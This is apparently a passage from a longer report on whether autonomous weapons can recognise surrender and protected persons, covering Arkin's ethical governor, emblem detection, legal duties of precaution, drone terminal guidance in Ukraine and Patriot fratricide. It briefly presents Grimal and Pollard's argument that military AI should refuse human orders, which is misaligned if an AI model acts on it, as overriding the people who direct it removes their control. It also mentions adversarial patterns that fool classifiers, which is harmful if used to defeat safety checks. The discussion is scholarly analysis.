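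Some weapons can divert to a safer place. On its final approach, the Anglo-French cruise missile Storm Shadow compares an infrared image of the area with a stored picture of the target. If it finds no match and the risk to the surroundings is high, it can fly to a crash point that planners chose beforehand. This helps prevent the missile from hitting the wrong building, but it doesn't protect refugees who have moved into the intended target, because the building still matches the picture. Planners also have to choose a crash point that will still be empty when the missile arrives.

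Other mechanisms limit how long a weapon stays dangerous. *Self-destruction* blows the weapon up, *self-neutralisation* makes it inoperable but leaves it intact, and *self-deactivation* happens when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. A 1996 protocol on landmines requires at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, and allows no more than one in 1,000 to still work after 120 days. A timer makes it less likely that the wrong person will encounter a live mine, but it does not detect who is there.

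### Arkin's ethical governor

The *ethical governor* is a much more ambitious design, part of the same robot architecture as the guilt variable that Sharkey criticised. Ronald Arkin and two colleagues built a prototype in 2009 with funding from the US Army. They took the name from the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. The governor is a piece of software that sits between the program that decides what a robot should do and the hardware that does it. It works roughly as follows:

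1. The robot's control program proposes a lethal action, such as bombing a convoy.
2. The governor converts sensor readings, maps and mission orders into statements, for instance that the target is inside the permitted area or close to a hospital.
3. It checks that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
4. It compares the statements with a list of prohibitions, and blocks the action if any of them applies.
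5. It looks for at least one obligation, meaning an order to engage this kind of target, and blocks the action if there is none.
6. It searches for the weapon and release point that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If the harm would still be too great for a target of that importance, it blocks the action.
7. If the action has passed every check, the governor lets it through.

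Each prohibition or obligation is a short record that both people and software can read. The record for cultural sites looks approximately like this:

```
type:     prohibition
origin:   laws of war
active:   yes
applies:  TargetDiscriminated AND
          TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark
```

If both conditions are true, the prohibition applies. The governor then blocks the proposed action and reports the responsible rule to the operator and the robot's planning software. Rules from the law of war are in a long-term store that nobody can change without special "two-key" permission. Rules for a particular mission are in a separate store so that commanders can change them more easily.

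Arkin's team tested the governor in a simulator, using a drone armed with missiles and 500-pound bombs. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside an area where it was permitted to attack. The control program proposed a strike, but the governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In the other, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor rejected release points that would have damaged either building and found one that spared both but might have killed the people in the taxi. The acceptable level of harm came from a table of invented values, in which the most important targets justified even "high" collateral damage.

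In both scenarios, the simulator supplied the facts, so the system did not have to do the hardest part, which is establishing them. The design assumes that a perception system will label each person or object, for example as a combatant or non-combatant, and attach a measure of certainty. Arkin's team called this a major assumption and said they believed accurate discrimination would ultimately be possible. The methods for combining evidence from outside sources were "yet to be determined".

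One line of the algorithm deals with surrender. If an identified target has surrendered or been wounded, the governor changes the target's status to non-combatant and alerts friendly forces to take a prisoner. That is the right response, but the prototype had no way to detect surrender or injury. If a family had replaced the soldiers in the requisitioned truck but the perception system still reported soldiers, the governor would check every rule correctly and approve the strike.

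The prototype showed that software can apply written prohibitions to given facts and produce a reason that a lawyer could check, which is harder to do with a learned system. Arkin told the technology writer Hyman that researchers hand in such projects and get "little or no feedback", and did not know whether the Pentagon intended to use the prototype. In an interview with Robohub, a robotics news site, Arkin described a later version of the governor for health care.

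### A shorter list of things to avoid

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, regard Arkin's governor as the most advanced attempt at a "maximally-just" machine that reasons about everything it may and may not do. They think this reasoning is prone to error, especially about proportionality, and propose a "minimally-just" weapon instead. People choose the target in the usual way, and the weapon checks only for a short list of signs that people or places are protected, such as a red cross, the location of a hospital, a sign of surrender or a surrender beacon. If one appears unexpectedly in the target area, the weapon overrides the order and switches to a failsafe, such as aborting the strike.

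Even an ordinary guided bomb could have this feature, since a person picks the target. Galliott and Scholz's examples include a missile fired at a Red Cross building and a guided bomb that hits a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses it. In an autonomous weapon, the feature would check targets that the weapon had found for itself.

They did not report a trial of the idea. They acknowledge that some items on the list are harder than others, and the differences are very large. Comparing a bomb's position with a map of hospitals is simple, and finding a clearly visible red cross in a photograph is not much harder. Recognising surrender or a disabling wound is as difficult for this weapon as for any other, however short the list. They argued for modest ambitions partly because much more capable AI might never arrive. That argument looks weaker now, but a short list is still easier to test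 than a complete code of conduct.

Even the red cross can be hard for a weapon to detect. In *A next-generation protective emblem*, Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2024) note that paint on a vehicle is visible only in ordinary light, while many weapons rely on radar or infrared sensors. They give the example of two British armoured vehicles of the same type, one used by engineers and the other by medics. Small painted emblems are almost the only difference between them.

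The German SMArt 155 artillery shell releases submunitions that search an area about 150 metres in radius. They measure an object's shape, material and temperature, and attack if two of the three match a target. A red cross changes none of these, so the medics' vehicle would probably match just as closely as the engineers' vehicle.

Hinck and colleagues propose an emblem that weapons could detect in several parts of the spectrum, with markings visible in infrared and an active radio or radar signal. Encryption and authentication would make the signal harder to fake. The law already allows medical units to identify themselves with lights, radio and radar beacons. But a beacon also reveals a hospital's position to anyone who wants to attack it, and hospitals in recent wars have been attacked after sharing their coordinates.

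Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that targeting software could already recognise protected emblems and that militaries have neglected this precaution. One of its examples is the Israeli strike in April 2024 on a marked convoy of the charity World Central Kitchen. Software that recognises only the emblems in the Geneva Conventions could have missed this convoy, because the vehicles carried the charity's own logo. The Israeli military also said its drone operators could not see the logo at night.

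A stored list of protected places works in the dark and without painted markings, but it has to be complete and up to date. The hospital in Kunduz was on such a list, but nobody had loaded it onto the gunship. A weapon with the list built in might not have fired. At Minab, American records wrongly described the school as a military site, so a list of protected places compiled from them would have left it out. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* doubts that the human error there can be separated from the targeting systems, because the systems shape how people process intelligence.

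A list from an independent source might have included it. Devitt, Scholz and Schless (2023) propose an international communications network called PAUSE, through which trusted parties would share information about protected people and places during a war. The network could correct an outdated database if armies trusted the reports and aid workers were willing to reveal their locations.

The other two strikes described earlier would have been harder to stop this way. Neither the convoy in Uruzgan nor Zemari Ahmadi's car in Kabul carried an emblem, stood on a listed site or signalled surrender.

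### Is restraint safer to automate than selection?

Galliott and Scholz's proposal has one clear advantage over automated target selection: software that can only cancel strikes people have already ordered cannot add a new victim. Suppose commanders order 1,000 strikes, 20 of them against protected people or objects, and an abort function detects half of these mistakes but wrongly cancels 3 per cent of the lawful strikes. It would prevent ten mistaken strikes and cancel about 29 lawful ones, though most of the lawful targets would still be there the next day.

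The argument is weaker for a weapon that also selects its own targets. An army might send such a weapon into a town only because it has an abort function. If so, the alternative was not sending the weapon at all, so every false strike in the town is an additional one.

A false abort can also kill, for example if Phalanx lets a missile through. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, want future military AI to keep verifying the target and to refuse mistaken human orders, including lawful orders that stem from revenge or fear. They compare this with an aircraft system that overrides the pilot to prevent a stall. They acknowledge in a footnote that a malfunctioning system of this kind led to the grounding of every Boeing 737 Max in 2019. It had pushed the noses of two airliners down in response to false sensor readings, and 346 people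 died.

An enemy can also exploit an abort function, for example by painting a red cross on an ammunition lorry. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is illegal, and that armies could expose it by checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross. They also limit the abort to protected things that are *unexpected*. If commanders know that the enemy is painting crosses on its lorries, they can allow for it when they choose the target, and the weapon will not abort. But a commander who wrongly believed that a real hospital was fake could use the same setting to override its emblem. If false crosses became common, armies would also be tempted to switch the function off, which would endanger real hospitals.

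Subtler tricks could fool the software. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which researchers put markings that resembled wear on stop signs, and an image classifier identified every one as a speed-limit sign. A similar pattern might hide a red cross from a weapon without a person noticing it. When another team showed the same signs to a detector, which has to find a sign in the scene before classifying it, the detector recognised all of them. Galliott and Scholz attribute the first result largely to the researchers having cropped the images by hand. Other researchers have since fooled detectors with printed patterns too, so detectors offer less protection than they seemed to in 2018. Galliott and Scholz recommend sharing the images and code openly so that everyone can test them, though this would also help anyone designing a pattern to defeat the software.

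People may also take less care if they expect the weapon to catch their mistakes. In the example of the 1,000 strikes, the abort function halves the number of false strikes only if commanders still make 20 mistakes. If they made 50, the function would stop 25 and let 25 through, five more than without it. A function that detects half of all mistakes leads to more false strikes if its presence causes the number of mistakes to more than double.

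There is little direct evidence on whether this would happen. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports two rounds of experiments in 2024 with 81 Australian trainee officers. The trainees watched short films of someone approaching or walking past a comrade and decided whether to shoot. The person might be holding a rifle or a camera, or a gun or a phone. Some films had labels that imitated AI software, and some labels were wrong. Neither correct nor wrong labels significantly affected the decisions.

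That is mildly reassuring, but the scenes were simple and the trainees could rely on their own eyes, unlike a commander who launches a weapon beyond the horizon. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues warn of *omission errors*, in which people fail to act because an automated system has not alerted them. They also describe "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine partly to feel less responsible for what follows. An abort function could encourage both. If the weapon has not aborted, its operator may conclude that nothing is wrong, even though it may have checked only for red crosses.

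The most common failure may be that the reason to stop is not on the weapon's list. Galliott and Scholz's list, for example, has no item that covers girls cutting grass with sickles, or a truck whose soldiers have left. An engineer could add each of these only after the event. The items that a weapon can detect are still worth including, as long as nobody takes the failure to detect any of them as proof that there is no reason to stop.

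### Stopping for any civilian

A much broader rule would cover many of those cases. The weapon would disengage whenever it detected a civilian within range of its blast, without weighing the harm against the value of the target. It would not need a table of acceptable deaths like the one in Arkin's prototype.

A weapon that called off its attack when it detected a child would have stopped some of the worst mistakes, if its detector had been good enough. Analysts watching the convoy in Uruzgan reported children, and the video from Kabul showed a child about two minutes before the launch. Seeing that a child was nearby did not require working out what the driver of the white Corolla was doing.

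The rule leaves some proportionality judgements to make. The ICRC expects attackers to count damage to civilian property and any indirect harm they can foresee. A strike on a radar in an empty field might also destroy a power line that supplies a hospital, and a camera used to detect people would not reveal that risk. Somebody would still have to consider such effects before launch.

Because civilians have no feature in common, the weapon would have to stop for anyone it had not positively identified as a combatant. A weapon that attacks only vehicles could follow a simpler rule and stop for any person on foot, so it would not have to distinguish soldiers from civilians. But enemy infantry could then protect a tank by walking beside it, which is lawful. Commanders could also protect their tanks by parking them among civilians, because this would stop the attack every time, even though the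 law forbids using civilians as shields.

How often the weapon could attack would depend heavily on how densely populated the area is. Suppose its blast is dangerous within 50 metres and civilians are spread at random. In countryside with ten people per square kilometre, no civilian would be within range about 92 per cent of the time. That figure falls to 46 per cent with 100 people per square kilometre, and to 2 per cent with 500. In a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, an average of 39 would be within range, and the weapon would almost never strike. Real civilians gather in some places and flee from others, so the figures would differ, but a weapon with a large warhead would be close to useless in an inhabited town.

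Many of those people would be indoors, where the weapon could not detect them. Treating every house as occupied would make the weapon even less useful, but otherwise it would attack beside a full house because the street was empty, which would defeat the purpose of the rule.

At sea, in a desert or on a front line that civilians have left, the rule would seldom interfere with an attack and would protect the occasional fishing boat or shepherd. The ICRC wants people to apply a similar limit before launch, by using autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. That is safer than relying on the weapon to notice them, because the detector becomes a backup and its failures matter less where there is usually nobody to detect.

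### Can a built-in abort satisfy the duty of precaution?

In the ICRC's view, a self-deactivation mechanism, a sensor-based fuse or any future feature of that kind does not "in and of itself" fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions. However good a weapon's abort function is, the people responsible for the attack must still take whatever other measures the circumstances allow.

Choosing an autonomous weapon also does not excuse commanders from precautions that another weapon would have made possible. Suppose a commander could attack a rocket launcher with either a drone whose pilot watches until impact or an autonomous missile that calls off its attack only if it detects a red cross. If the pilot could avoid more civilian harm, the commander may have to choose the drone. The missile's speed would be no defence for failing to intervene, because the commander chose the missile.

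Technical features still matter when a commander chooses between autonomous weapons. The ICRC says the law may sometimes require using one that a person can quickly deactivate rather than one that nobody can stop. If a person can't quickly deactivate a weapon, the ICRC wants it to have a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, with self-deactivation as a backup.

Grimal and Pollard argue that commanders will eventually have a duty to use machines that can refuse orders. The two positions are compatible, since a precaution can be compulsory without being enough. If a cheap emblem detector reliably prevented some strikes on hospitals, an army that could easily install one would struggle to justify not doing so, but it would still have to keep its list of hospitals up to date.

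### Sparing people the law allows soldiers to kill

Soldiers sometimes choose not to shoot a lawful target, and even an abort function that recognised every protected person would lack this restraint. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, but Orwell did not shoot, partly because someone holding up his trousers was visibly "a fellow-creature".

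In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) base an argument against autonomous weapons on this story from the philosopher Michael Walzer. They assume for the sake of argument that the weapons can follow the law at least as well as soldiers do. The law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to, so there is always a chance that a soldier will hold back. An autonomous weapon removes that chance at the moment of the strike. If armies used such weapons widely, they might apply all the force the law allows, against every lawful target, all the time.

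Arkin's governor allows a strike only if an order obliges the robot to engage, which is stricter than the law in one way. But once the order applies and no prohibition does, nothing in the governor makes the robot hold back. The man with the trousers would be an identified enemy soldier in a permitted area, so the governor would let the robot shoot him.

Shany and Shereshevsky base their argument on choice rather than compassion. They argue that human dignity depends partly on believing that nobody's fate is fixed in advance, a belief that matters to the person under attack as well as to the soldier with the gun. If they relied on soldiers' feelings, critics could answer that soldiers also act out of anger and cruelty, which may lead to more deaths than pity prevents.

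They accept that autonomous weapons could reduce death and suffering so dramatically that this outweighed the loss of choice. They also accept that the part of their argument that rests on the law being permissive would weaken if engineers built weapons that sometimes spared lawful targets, though they see few signs that states plan to build such weapons.

The argument also applies to much of modern warfare. A gun crew firing at coordinates 20 kilometres away cannot see, as Orwell could, whether a man is holding up his trousers, and cannot recall the shell. Shany and Shereshevsky could reply that a person has at least decided to fire at that target, whereas someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit. That is a real difference, but a smaller one than between Orwell and a machine. Commanders can also still show some restraint when they decide how many weapons to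 launch, where, and against which types of target. Nobody has counted how often soldiers spare lawful targets, so it is hard to estimate how many lives their restraint saves.

Engineers could write a rule that spares soldiers who are undressed, bathing or asleep, and it might save more of them than Orwell's example has. They could also program a weapon to spare one lawful target in every hundred at random. This would restore the uncertainty about who dies that Shany and Shereshevsky value, but few people would call it mercy. Their objection therefore depends on whether a person makes the choice, so improving what a weapon can detect would not resolve it.

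## If the weapon cannot recognise the cues, who must stop the attack?

At 10.00 a commander launches a weapon to search a valley for enemy tanks. At 11.40 it finds one whose crew have turned the turret backwards and are standing beside the tank with their hands up. The weapon's software cannot represent surrender, and it strikes a minute later. The commander last saw pictures of the valley before the launch, and nobody on the attacking side saw the crew give up.

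Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to verify a target beforehand and to cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful, but it does not settle who should have stopped this attack. Lawyers' answers depend largely on when they think the attack began. If it began at ten, it was already under way when the weapon found the tank, and someone should have cancelled it. If it began at 11.40, verification was still unfinished, and only a machine was there to complete it.

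### When an attack begins and verification ends

The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". This definition easily fits a rifle shot, but it is unclear how it applies to a weapon that searches for hours before it strikes. Sari finds several possible starting points for such an attack in the legal literature: when a person activates the weapon, when the weapon identifies a possible target, when it selects that target, or when it releases force.

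The ICRC chooses activation, though it acknowledges that views diverge. It reasons that states and armed groups are abstractions that can follow the law only through people's decisions, so people must make the legal assessments. Since by definition nobody intervenes after activation, they must do so beforehand. The ICRC also points to the 1996 protocol on landmines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment someone lays a mine, perhaps months before anyone steps on it.

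On this view, the commander had to consider at ten o'clock everything that might trigger a strike anywhere in the valley for as long as the weapon could fly, including foreseeable changes. If the enemy army was collapsing, the commander had to foresee that crews might surrender. A commander who could not rule that out had to search a smaller area for a shorter time, or use something else.

The ICRC thinks the commander's job continues after launch. It wants designers to let the user monitor the situation and deactivate the weapon in time. The user is therefore responsible for foreseeing a surrender before launch and, where the design allows, for watching for one afterwards.

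Sari objects that the first of these tasks cannot be completed. Article 57 requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", which means particular people and objects. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia read the law similarly in the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general at the siege of Sarajevo. The defence argued that attacks were justified because the zones they hit were military in character, and the appeal judges replied that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants case by case. Norway's military manual requires attackers to identify a person again after losing sight of them. The commander in the valley had only a category of target at ten o'clock, so there was no particular tank to verify.

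The same difficulty affects proportionality, because nobody can estimate the civilian harm around a target without knowing where the target is. Sari therefore calls activation "the wrong legal moment" for most of these duties. When an assessment is needed after activation, the weapon can send its sensor data to a person, which takes time, make the assessment itself, if it is good enough, or disengage. Over the valley, a weapon that could not interpret people standing beside a tank would have to refer the decision to a person or disengage, and the people who planned the attack would be responsible for making sure that it did.

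In practice, the two views are closer than they look. Under both, the commander has to decide at ten whether to launch, and cannot do anything about a tank that nobody has found. The views differ over errors that the commander expects. Suppose tests suggest that 1 strike in 200 will hit a crew that has surrendered. The ICRC wants users to "ensure that any and all possible strikes" comply with the law, which is hard to reconcile with a known error rate. Sari treats verification as a duty to make every feasible effort, which a commander can fulfil even if some strikes go wrong.

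The drafting history supports Sari. The conference that negotiated the Protocol rejected as unrealistic a draft under which attackers "shall ensure" that they have duly identified a military objective. But that only settles how hard an attacker must try to verify a target. Article 41 separately forbids attacking anyone who should be recognised as surrendering, and a commander who uses a weapon knowing that it cannot recognise surrender at all has made no effort to recognise it.

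### Does a person have to make the judgement?

If verification continues after launch, a machine has to do some of it. Sari sees nothing in Article 57 that forbids this, and notes that the equally authoritative French text uses a phrase for "those who plan or decide" that is not limited to human beings. But if people could feasibly verify the target with more confidence than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires involving them, other things being equal. The exception is when the delay would destroy the military advantage and the machine can verify targets well enough.

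Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues more broadly that the law does not require human judgement in targeting. On this reading, Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not specify who or what must carry it out. States have not agreed on a requirement for human judgement either. Germany and Greece think the law demands some human control over selecting and engaging targets. The United States disagrees, and Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, said in 2019 that there was "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system". Jensen wants the standard to be the best possible application of the law, whether by a person or a machine.

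Jensen borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof to show how little judgement the person who releases a weapon may already exercise. A targeting team that includes a lawyer reviews and approves a target. An F-16 pilot receives a briefing on it, and the details go into the aircraft's computer. Bad weather hides the target, so the pilot relies on the briefing, the computer's cue for when to release and the bomb's guidance system, without seeing the target or analysing its legal status. Few people would call the strike unlawful for that reason.

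The example is good evidence that someone other than the person who drops the bomb can judge the target. It is weaker evidence that no person needs to judge it, because a lawyer and several analysts had examined this target. Ekelhof concludes that many people share control over a strike. When an autonomous weapon finds a tank that nobody knew about, those people have shared control over the category of target, the area and the software, but none of them has considered that particular tank.

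Jensen also sets aside the question of what technology can do, arguing that a machine may carry out the legal analysis if it can do so adequately. Meeting that condition is most of the problem when a weapon must recognise a surrender through smoke. Jensen accepts that nobody can cancel a missile or shell after firing it, but argues that all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, whether the reason comes from outside or from their own sensors. Jensen adds that states should test this ability before fielding the weapons.

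The ICRC, Sari and Jensen therefore agree more about the valley attack than about the principle. The ICRC would fault the commander for launching without allowing for surrender, Sari would fault the planners for using a weapon that neither disengaged nor requested human help, and Jensen would fault the state for fielding the weapon.

### Shells and missiles cannot see a surrender either

Jensen does not explain why an autonomous weapon should have to do something that an artillery shell does not. A shell may be in the air for a minute, and it will land in the same place even if the people below surrender, faint or run away in that time. The law has never banned artillery for this reason.

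In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood relies heavily on a comparison with bombs and shells. They cannot tell one person from another, so the law requires the people who use them to do it. The same should hold for an autonomous weapon, whose limitations restrict where a commander may use it but do not make the weapon itself unlawful.

Wood also argues that attackers' duties depend on what they can be expected to know. Under the Rendulic rule, courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. The rule is named after Lothar Rendulic, a German general whom an American tribunal acquitted of unlawfully devastating northern Norway, because he had believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue him. Infantry clearing a trench can hear screams and see the men in front of them, so they have to spare some of the wounded. A pilot making repeated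 passes over the same trench has almost no chance of noticing who can no longer fight, and the law does not require it. Wood says the standard for an autonomous weapon depends on its sensors and its distance from the fighting.

A pilot may be excused for missing a surrender because the aircraft is high up and moving fast, and the same reasoning works well for a weapon that resembles the aircraft. But many small drones approach within a few metres of a soldier with a camera running, so their view is closer to that of an infantry soldier. If a person watching the same video would be expected to notice raised hands, it is hard to see why the drone's owner should be excused because its software ignores them. The commander's ignorance of the surrender results from choosing a weapon that cannot recognise one. The ICRC argues that commanders may have to choose a different weapon to spare civilians,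 and this argument extends naturally to soldiers who are trying to surrender.

Wood concedes much of this. He writes that those carrying out attacks must be able to recognise when an enemy is incapacitated, or else be limited so that they can attack only people who clearly are not incapacitated. That is stricter than anything the law requires of a gun crew. He also accepts that a weapon with no limits on time or area "could present grave risks".

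Sparrow argues that a weapon's need to recognise surrender depends on how much it does on its own between release and impact. A weapon is on a "tight leash" if it travels fast or over a short distance and chooses among a few targets that someone is watching at the moment of launch. That person can check that none of the targets is surrendering, so the weapon need not. Sparrow compares it to a homing torpedo, which may run for several minutes. If the enemy ship surrenders in that time and the torpedo sinks it anyway, he considers this a tragedy but not a war crime. A weapon is on a "long leash" if it travels or loiters for a significant period, or perhaps if it has a lot of freedom to choose its target. Such a weapon has a much stronger need to recognise surrender itself.

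The longer a weapon searches, the weaker the comparison with artillery becomes. Suppose someone confirms at launch that a target is lawful. For soldiers in a failing defence, assume a 0.1 per cent chance each minute that this changes, through surrender, wounds or anything else, and for a military radar, a tenth of that. The Harpy, the Israeli weapon that hunts radars, can search for about two and a half hours, and a newer version for up to nine. Over two and a half hours, the chance of a change would be about 14 per cent for the soldiers and 1.5 per cent for the radar. Over nine hours, it would be about 42 per cent for the soldiers and 5 per cent for the radar.

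| Time from last human check to impact | Chance that soldiers have become protected | Chance that a radar has |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute (a shell) | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 5 minutes (a torpedo) | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 2.5 hours | 14% | 1.5% |
| 9 hours | 42% | 5% |

The rates are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. A long search for radars may carry no more risk of this kind than a slow torpedo fired at a ship full of people who want to surrender. A long search for soldiers carries much more risk than either. The table also understates the risk from weapons that search, because it assumes that someone checked the target at launch. If nobody did, the risk also includes the chance that the target was never lawful.

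Artillery is also easier to stop than the comparison suggests. Nobody can recall a shell, but an observer who sees a white flag can radio the guns to stop before they fire the next one. Aircrews can sometimes redirect a bomb after dropping it. A laser-guided bomb steers towards a spot of laser light on the target, so if a child walks into view, the crew can move the spot to an empty field they picked beforehand. They need a clear view and several seconds to do this.

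### Locking on and selecting in Ukraine

Small drones in Ukraine raise the same problem at close range. A pilot steers a first-person-view drone by radio, but the link often fails near the target because of jamming, or because hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends. Both armies have responded with *terminal guidance*, software that flies the last part of the route without a pilot.

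Usually, the pilot finds a target on the video and marks it. The software stores what that part of the image looks like, finds it again in each new frame, and steers the drone to keep it in the centre. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law advertises a module that does this over roughly the last 500 metres. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated in 2025 that such software raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. In July 2025, the company Auterion announced that it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract.

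Drones that a pilot locks onto a target are not autonomous weapons under the standard definition, because a person has chosen the particular tank or soldier. This exclusion is partly why the ICRC could write in 2026 that armed forces use autonomous weapons against objects rather than people, even though a pilot can lock a drone onto a soldier as easily as onto a lorry.

The distinction matters for verification because the pilot has looked at this target and can be expected to have checked it a few seconds ago, which is what Sparrow means by a tight leash. It matters much less when a reason to stop appears after the lock, because the software follows the target's appearance. A soldier who drops a rifle and raises both hands still looks enough like the stored image for the drone to keep following.

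The pilot's ability to call off the attack depends mainly on the link. While it works, the pilot can typically release the lock or steer away. Once it fails, terminal guidance carries the drone on to the target, as designed, and the pilot can no longer abort. Since 2024 both armies have also flown large numbers of drones that trail a thin optical fibre back to the pilot. Jamming does not affect the fibre, so unless it snaps, the pilot has a picture and full control until impact.

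The boundary between locking on and selecting is also easy to cross. If the software loses a locked-on lorry behind a barn and follows a different one out, it has in effect selected the second lorry. If a pilot marks a line of trees and leaves the software to find a vehicle there, the software has again selected the target. Some drones go further by design. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. There may be no pilot who has seen such a drone's target, and if the drone flies without a link, no one can intervene after launch.

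### How much time does an abort button give?

A working link still leaves the operator very little time. Suppose a drone closes on a soldier at 30 metres a second, and the operator needs 5.5 seconds to act: three to notice that the soldier is surrendering, two to decide, and half a second to press the button and get the signal through. The drone covers 165 metres in that time, so a surrender that begins any closer than that comes too late. If jamming also cuts the link for the last 300 metres, the signal has to arrive before the drone gets there:

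```
distance covered while the operator reacts:   30 × 5.5  = 165 m
distance flown without a link:                            300 m
latest point at which the cue can appear:     165 + 300 = 465 m
time left before impact at that point:        465 ÷ 30  = 15.5 s
```

The soldier must therefore begin to surrender at least 15.5 seconds before impact, probably without knowing there is a deadline. If the blind stretch were 500 metres, the deadline would be about 22 seconds before impact.

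Flying more slowly makes this worse. At 15 metres a second, the drone covers only about 83 metres while the operator reacts, but it takes 20 seconds to cross the 300 metres without a link, so the soldier has to surrender at least 25.5 seconds before impact. Switching to terminal guidance later helps considerably, if the link holds. If only the last 100 metres were without a link, the operator could stop an attack by a drone at full speed when the surrender began about nine seconds before impact.

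All this assumes that the operator can see the soldier's hands. On a drone whose camera has a 90-degree field of view and an image 1,280 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 73 centimetres at 465 metres, so a standing man is two or three pixels tall. His raised forearms become about one pixel thick only when the drone is some 50 metres away, less than two seconds before impact. The operator of this drone would see the surrender long after it was too late to act on it.

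A zoom lens would help, and so would a second drone watching from nearby, which Ukrainian crews often use. The second drone can give its operator a steady, close view of the target for minutes before the strike, making the surrender visible sooner. But it cannot restore a lost link to the attacking drone, so it gives no one more time to stop the attack in its final moments.

An operator who supervises several weapons can take longer to notice a surrender. If one operator watches five drones in turn for three seconds each, a surrender that begins just after the operator looks away from the first drone goes unseen for 12 seconds. Adding the 5.5-second reaction time gives 17.5 seconds, or 525 metres of flight, even with a perfect link.

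The consequences of a missed deadline depend on what the weapon does when it receives no response. If it needs permission to strike, a lost signal or a distracted operator leads to a false abort, but if it strikes unless someone vetoes it, the same failure can lead to a false strike. Both designs let a person decide whether to stop the attack, so a government could describe either as human control. An army worried about jamming has a reason to prefer the veto, because otherwise the enemy could stop every attack by cutting the link.

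### Operators who trust the machine

Even an operator who has enough time to stop an attack may not do so. The Patriot, an American air-defence system, tracks objects with radar, classifies them and can fire automatically or with an operator's approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado returning from a mission. Its computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because of how the jet was descending. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was not working. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. The British board of inquiry found that the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not prepared them well for false alarms. It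 also thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed if the crew had waited. Ten days later, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had tracked as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and reached a similar view. The system was largely automatic, and the army had trained operators to trust its software. That suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill someone eventually. An operator who approved everything the computer recommended would nearly always have been right about the missiles, but would have added no protection for the aircraft.

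The operators' trust in the system was only part of the problem. The transponder had failed, the battery's communications were incomplete, and the crew might have died if they had wrongly ignored a real anti-radiation missile. But a human check is supposed to be useful in those conditions. The crew had roughly ten times as long as the drone operator's 5.5 seconds, but their radar display showed only the system's interpretation of the signal, and nothing on it looked like a Tornado.

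Laboratory work suggests that people are worse at catching a machine's failures when it is consistently reliable. In 1993 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked volunteers to fly a simple simulated aircraft by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and to step in whenever the system missed a fault. They caught only about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them.

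The volunteers were not soldiers and nobody's life depended on them, so the figures do not carry over to a battlefield. Still, the experiment shows a problem with relying on a person to compensate for what a weapon cannot recognise. Suppose a weapon correctly handles 99 of every 100 surrenders. Its operator may supervise it for months without needing to intervene, probably while doing other work, and then have a few seconds to notice a surrender it misses.

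Airport security services face a similar problem, because screeners hardly ever see a real bomb. The services therefore insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures and record who spots them. An army could do the same with recorded or simulated surrenders during training. It could hardly do so during an attack, because an operator who responded correctly to a fake surrender would call off a lawful strike.

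## What rules have states and others proposed in response?

Most of the rules that states and campaigners have proposed would keep autonomous weapons away from the targets and places where recognition is hardest, or give a person the chance to step in. Few would make the weapons better at recognising protected people. Governments that oppose new rules reply that existing law already covers these weapons, and that testing can show where an army may lawfully use them.

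The main forum for this argument is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties whose protocols restrict mines, blinding lasers and other weapons. From 2024 to 2026 the convention's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) met in Geneva to draft elements of a possible agreement. Diplomats call the group's working draft the *rolling text*. The convention's parties decide by consensus, so any one state can block a decision.

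### Banning the hardest cases

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit any autonomous weapon that targets people or whose functioning and effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has called for similar bans.

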